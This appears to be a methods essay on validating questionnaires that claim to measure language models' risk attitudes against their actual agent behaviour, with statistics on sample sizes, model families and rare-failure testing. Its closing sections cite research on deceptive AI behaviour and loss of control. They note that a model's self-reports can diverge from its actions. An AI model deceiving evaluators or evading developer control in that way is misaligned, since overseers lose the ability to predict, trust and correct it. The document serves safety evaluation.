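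At least one of the tasks should be an agent run, since a questionnaire's success in predicting choices in a card game is weak evidence that it predicts how agents act. Adding a second, cheaper task helps explain why a questionnaire fails. If behavior in the card game predicts behavior in the agent run and the questionnaire predicts neither, the questionnaire is probably the problem. If the two tasks don't predict each other either, models may have no general risk attitude for a questionnaire to measure.

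A questionnaire could also correlate with the agent run without measuring caution. Suppose more capable models give more cautious answers and are also better at remembering to make backups. The questionnaire would then predict backups, but an ordinary capability test might predict them just as well. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the standard safeguard of checking that a measure does not correlate with things it should be unrelated to. Here, the evaluator should check that the questionnaire still predicts backups among equally capable models.

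The measure of behaviour needs checking too. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, expecting guarded models to use more of them. But the models that people rated as more guarded tended to use fewer (a correlation of −0.42), so he did not interpret the count. A program that searches an agent's log for risky commands could make a similar error, for instance by counting every deletion of a temporary file. A person should therefore read a sample of the logs.

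Noisy measures of behaviour also hide real relationships. The human ratings in Contreras's study had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at most at about 0.55 to 0.78.

### Fix the analysis and the number of models

Before collecting data, the evaluator should write down the scoring rules, the main comparison, the number of models and the result that would count as failure. An evaluator who instead tries 20 independent comparisons between unrelated measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level. Contreras registered his plan in advance, listed every departure from it, and treated later analyses as exploratory.

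The number of models matters more than the number of answers. For a between-model correlation, each model supplies only one pair of scores, however often it answers the questions. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to a quantity whose error is roughly the same size for any *r*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

Suppose a risk score correlates at 0.13 with behaviour across 25 models. Then *z* is 0.131 with a standard error of 0.213, so its 95% interval runs from −0.287 to 0.549. This converts to an interval of −0.28 to 0.50 for the correlation, so the questionnaire could be fairly useful, useless or somewhat misleading. Contreras's figure of 0.13 for self-reports and judge models has a narrower interval, 0.02 to 0.23, but it is an average over five scales.

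The same conversion gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% significance level:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84)/*z*)² + 3

The last column of the table shows how much each correlation would help someone choosing between two models, assuming that scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve.

| True correlation | Independent models needed | Chance that the model with the bolder score takes more risks |
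|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |

A study of 25 models can therefore reliably detect only a strong relationship. Even with a correlation of 0.3, which takes 85 models to detect, an evaluator using the questionnaire to choose between two models would pick the right one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These numbers assume that the models are independent, but models from one family share much of their training data and methods. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of models from their behaviour alone, and families such as Qwen3 and Llama 3 grouped together. With families of equal size, the variance of the estimated correlation grows by a factor of roughly:

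1 + (models per family − 1) × family share for scores × family share for behaviour

A family share is the proportion of variation between models that comes from differences between families. Suppose the 85 models come from 17 families of five, and both shares are 0.5. The factor is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, so the 85 models provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. The evaluator would need about 170 models to get as much information as 85 independent ones would provide.

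Running one model under 50 personas doesn't solve this problem, because it only provides evidence about the correlation within that model. A useful check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one model family each time. When Contreras did this, none of his conclusions about self-reports and behaviour changed, although his verbosity scale was much less internally consistent without OpenAI's four models.

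### When the models are too alike

A study can also miss a real relationship because its models are too similar. Suppose the correlation is *r* in a wide population of models, and the questionnaire scores of the tested models have only a fraction *u* of that population's spread. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the study will find a correlation of about:

*ur*/√(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

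With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3, this is 0.15/√0.7725, or about 0.17. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 267 models instead of 29. Leading models may well be this similar, since most of the recent ones are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles.

The 0.5 figure applies to someone choosing from the wider population of models. A company choosing among several similar leading models should expect 0.17, and correcting that figure upwards would exaggerate how much the questionnaire can help.

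An evaluator can make the opposite mistake by adding artificially extreme models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed twelve models to adopt each of seven risk attitudes, from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, then estimated the resulting attitudes from multiple-choice questions. In eleven of the models, the instructed and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more. Including these instructed models in a validation study would widen the spread of scores and could produce a high correlation between scores and actions, but models without such instructions would differ much less from one another.

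### Test the prediction on new tasks and new versions

The evaluator should next use the questionnaire to predict behaviour in tasks that had no influence on its items or scoring. This checks whether the questionnaire captures more than the peculiarities of the original tasks. For the code-maintenance agent, a new task could involve overwriting a database instead of deleting a folder.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran a test of this kind, using exam and reasoning questions instead of risky actions. They trained a program to predict which questions each of twelve models would answer correctly. One version used ratings of how much each question demanded each of 18 abilities. A second version added ratings of how much the question called for risk aversion, extraversion and a willingness to answer without enough knowledge.

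The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the program scored a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing would give 0.5. When the test questions came from the same six benchmarks as the training questions, the extra ratings raised accuracy by only 0.0015, which was not significant. When the test questions came from a benchmark the program had not seen, the ratings raised accuracy by 0.019, with improvements for ten of the twelve models. This is encouraging because evaluators need predictions for unfamiliar tasks. But the gain was small, and it came from three tendencies combined, so it doesn't show that risk aversion helped.

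The evaluator also needs to repeat the check for every new version of a model, since further training can change its answers, its behaviour or the link between them. That link can differ greatly even between models from one developer. In Kocielnik and colleagues' same-session tests, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who assumed that Haiku's result also applied to Sonnet would have tended to predict the opposite of what Sonnet did.

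It is also hard to guess which way a new version's behaviour will change. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the setting of a gamble affected GPT-4o's choices in ten of their tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's in only one. In plain gambles, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors, although newer models generally moved towards risk neutrality. The evaluator may not need to repeat the whole study for a new version. They can give it the same questionnaire and agent tasks, and investigate further if its behaviour falls outside the range predicted from its answers.

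### What each use requires

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | A between-model correlation among models like the candidates |
| Spotting a change between versions | Changes in score that go with changes in behaviour, across many pairs of versions |
| Predicting one deployment | Accurate forecasts of how often the behaviour happens with that deployment's prompts, tools and stakes |
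| Ruling out dangerous conduct | Direct tests of the dangerous action, with enough runs to detect it at the rate that matters |

A questionnaire that ranks models well can still fail to detect a change between versions. The evaluator first needs to know whether a change in score is larger than the noise. If each version's average score has a standard error of 0.1 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.1 × √2, or 0.14, so a change of less than about 0.28 points could easily be due to chance. A larger change is useful only if similar changes in score have accompanied changes in behaviour before. An unchanged score doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour is unchanged, since a model that already gives the most cautious answer to every question can't get a more cautious score even if it becomes more careful.

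Predicting how one agent will behave in a deployment is harder than ranking several agents, because the evaluator needs a rate and not just an order. If every agent skips backups twice as often as the questionnaire predicts, the correlation is perfect but all the forecasts are wrong. The forecasts may also be imprecise, since a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by only 13% (1 − √(1 − 0.5²)) compared with predicting the average for every model. The evaluator should therefore compare the questionnaire with a few trial runs of the agent in its intended job, which might predict its behaviour better.

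### Why rare, costly failures need more than a correlation

Suppose questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.5 with models' tendency to take dangerous risks, both follow a bell curve, and the 1% of models with the strongest tendency are dangerous. Choosing only from the half with the more cautious scores would reduce the share of dangerous models from 1% to about 0.13%, but about one in 15 dangerous models would still be in that half. The calculation also assumes the relationship is equally strong among extreme models, which a study with no examples of the dangerous behaviour can't test.

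Good average performance can hide differences in rare failures too. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) retested four robot skills, each in 300 new arrangements of objects. All four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their rates of aborting for safety ranged from almost zero to 3–4%. The original test used 100 attempts per skill, and a skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without aborting.

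*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a test without failures can establish. If failures are independent and happen in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing none in 299 trials is just under 5%. If a failure happens once in 10,000 agent runs, it takes about 30,000 runs to make the chance of missing it that low. An agent with that failure rate would still fail about ten times in 100,000 runs.

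Random testing becomes impractical for rarer failures. Kaur calculates that when the suspected failure rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence against it, because they would not halve the odds of that rate compared with a rate half as high. This matters for system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, because according to Kaur developers use them to present test results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

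Tests designed to provoke the failure can provide much more information per run. Suppose a dangerous agent fails such a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then reduces the odds that the agent is dangerous by a factor of nine. A high failure rate alone doesn't make a test informative, because safe agents might fail it as often as dangerous ones. A questionnaire might help an evaluator decide which models to examine first, but a model that scores as cautious should still take these tests.

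Evaluators can also estimate the risk of failures that did not appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even when no harmful output had appeared. For the largest probabilities, −ln(−ln *p*) rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted this line to the ten most dangerous prompts and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

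That method assumes the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use, and agent runs vary more than single prompts. An evaluator could try something similar by replaying the moment before a risky deletion many times and recording how often the agent makes a backup. This would estimate the danger at that moment, but not how often the agent gets into such situations.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that responsible researchers may be unable to make tests of the most dangerous behaviours fully realistic. They rated 19 studies of behaviour that could leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. None scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use, though the studies covered only models released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues still advise regulators to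 give behavioural tests of deception priority over self-reports. Where testing can't rule out a failure, the people deploying an agent can limit the damage. For example, automatic backups of every folder that the agent can't delete protect the owner's files however much risk the agent takes.
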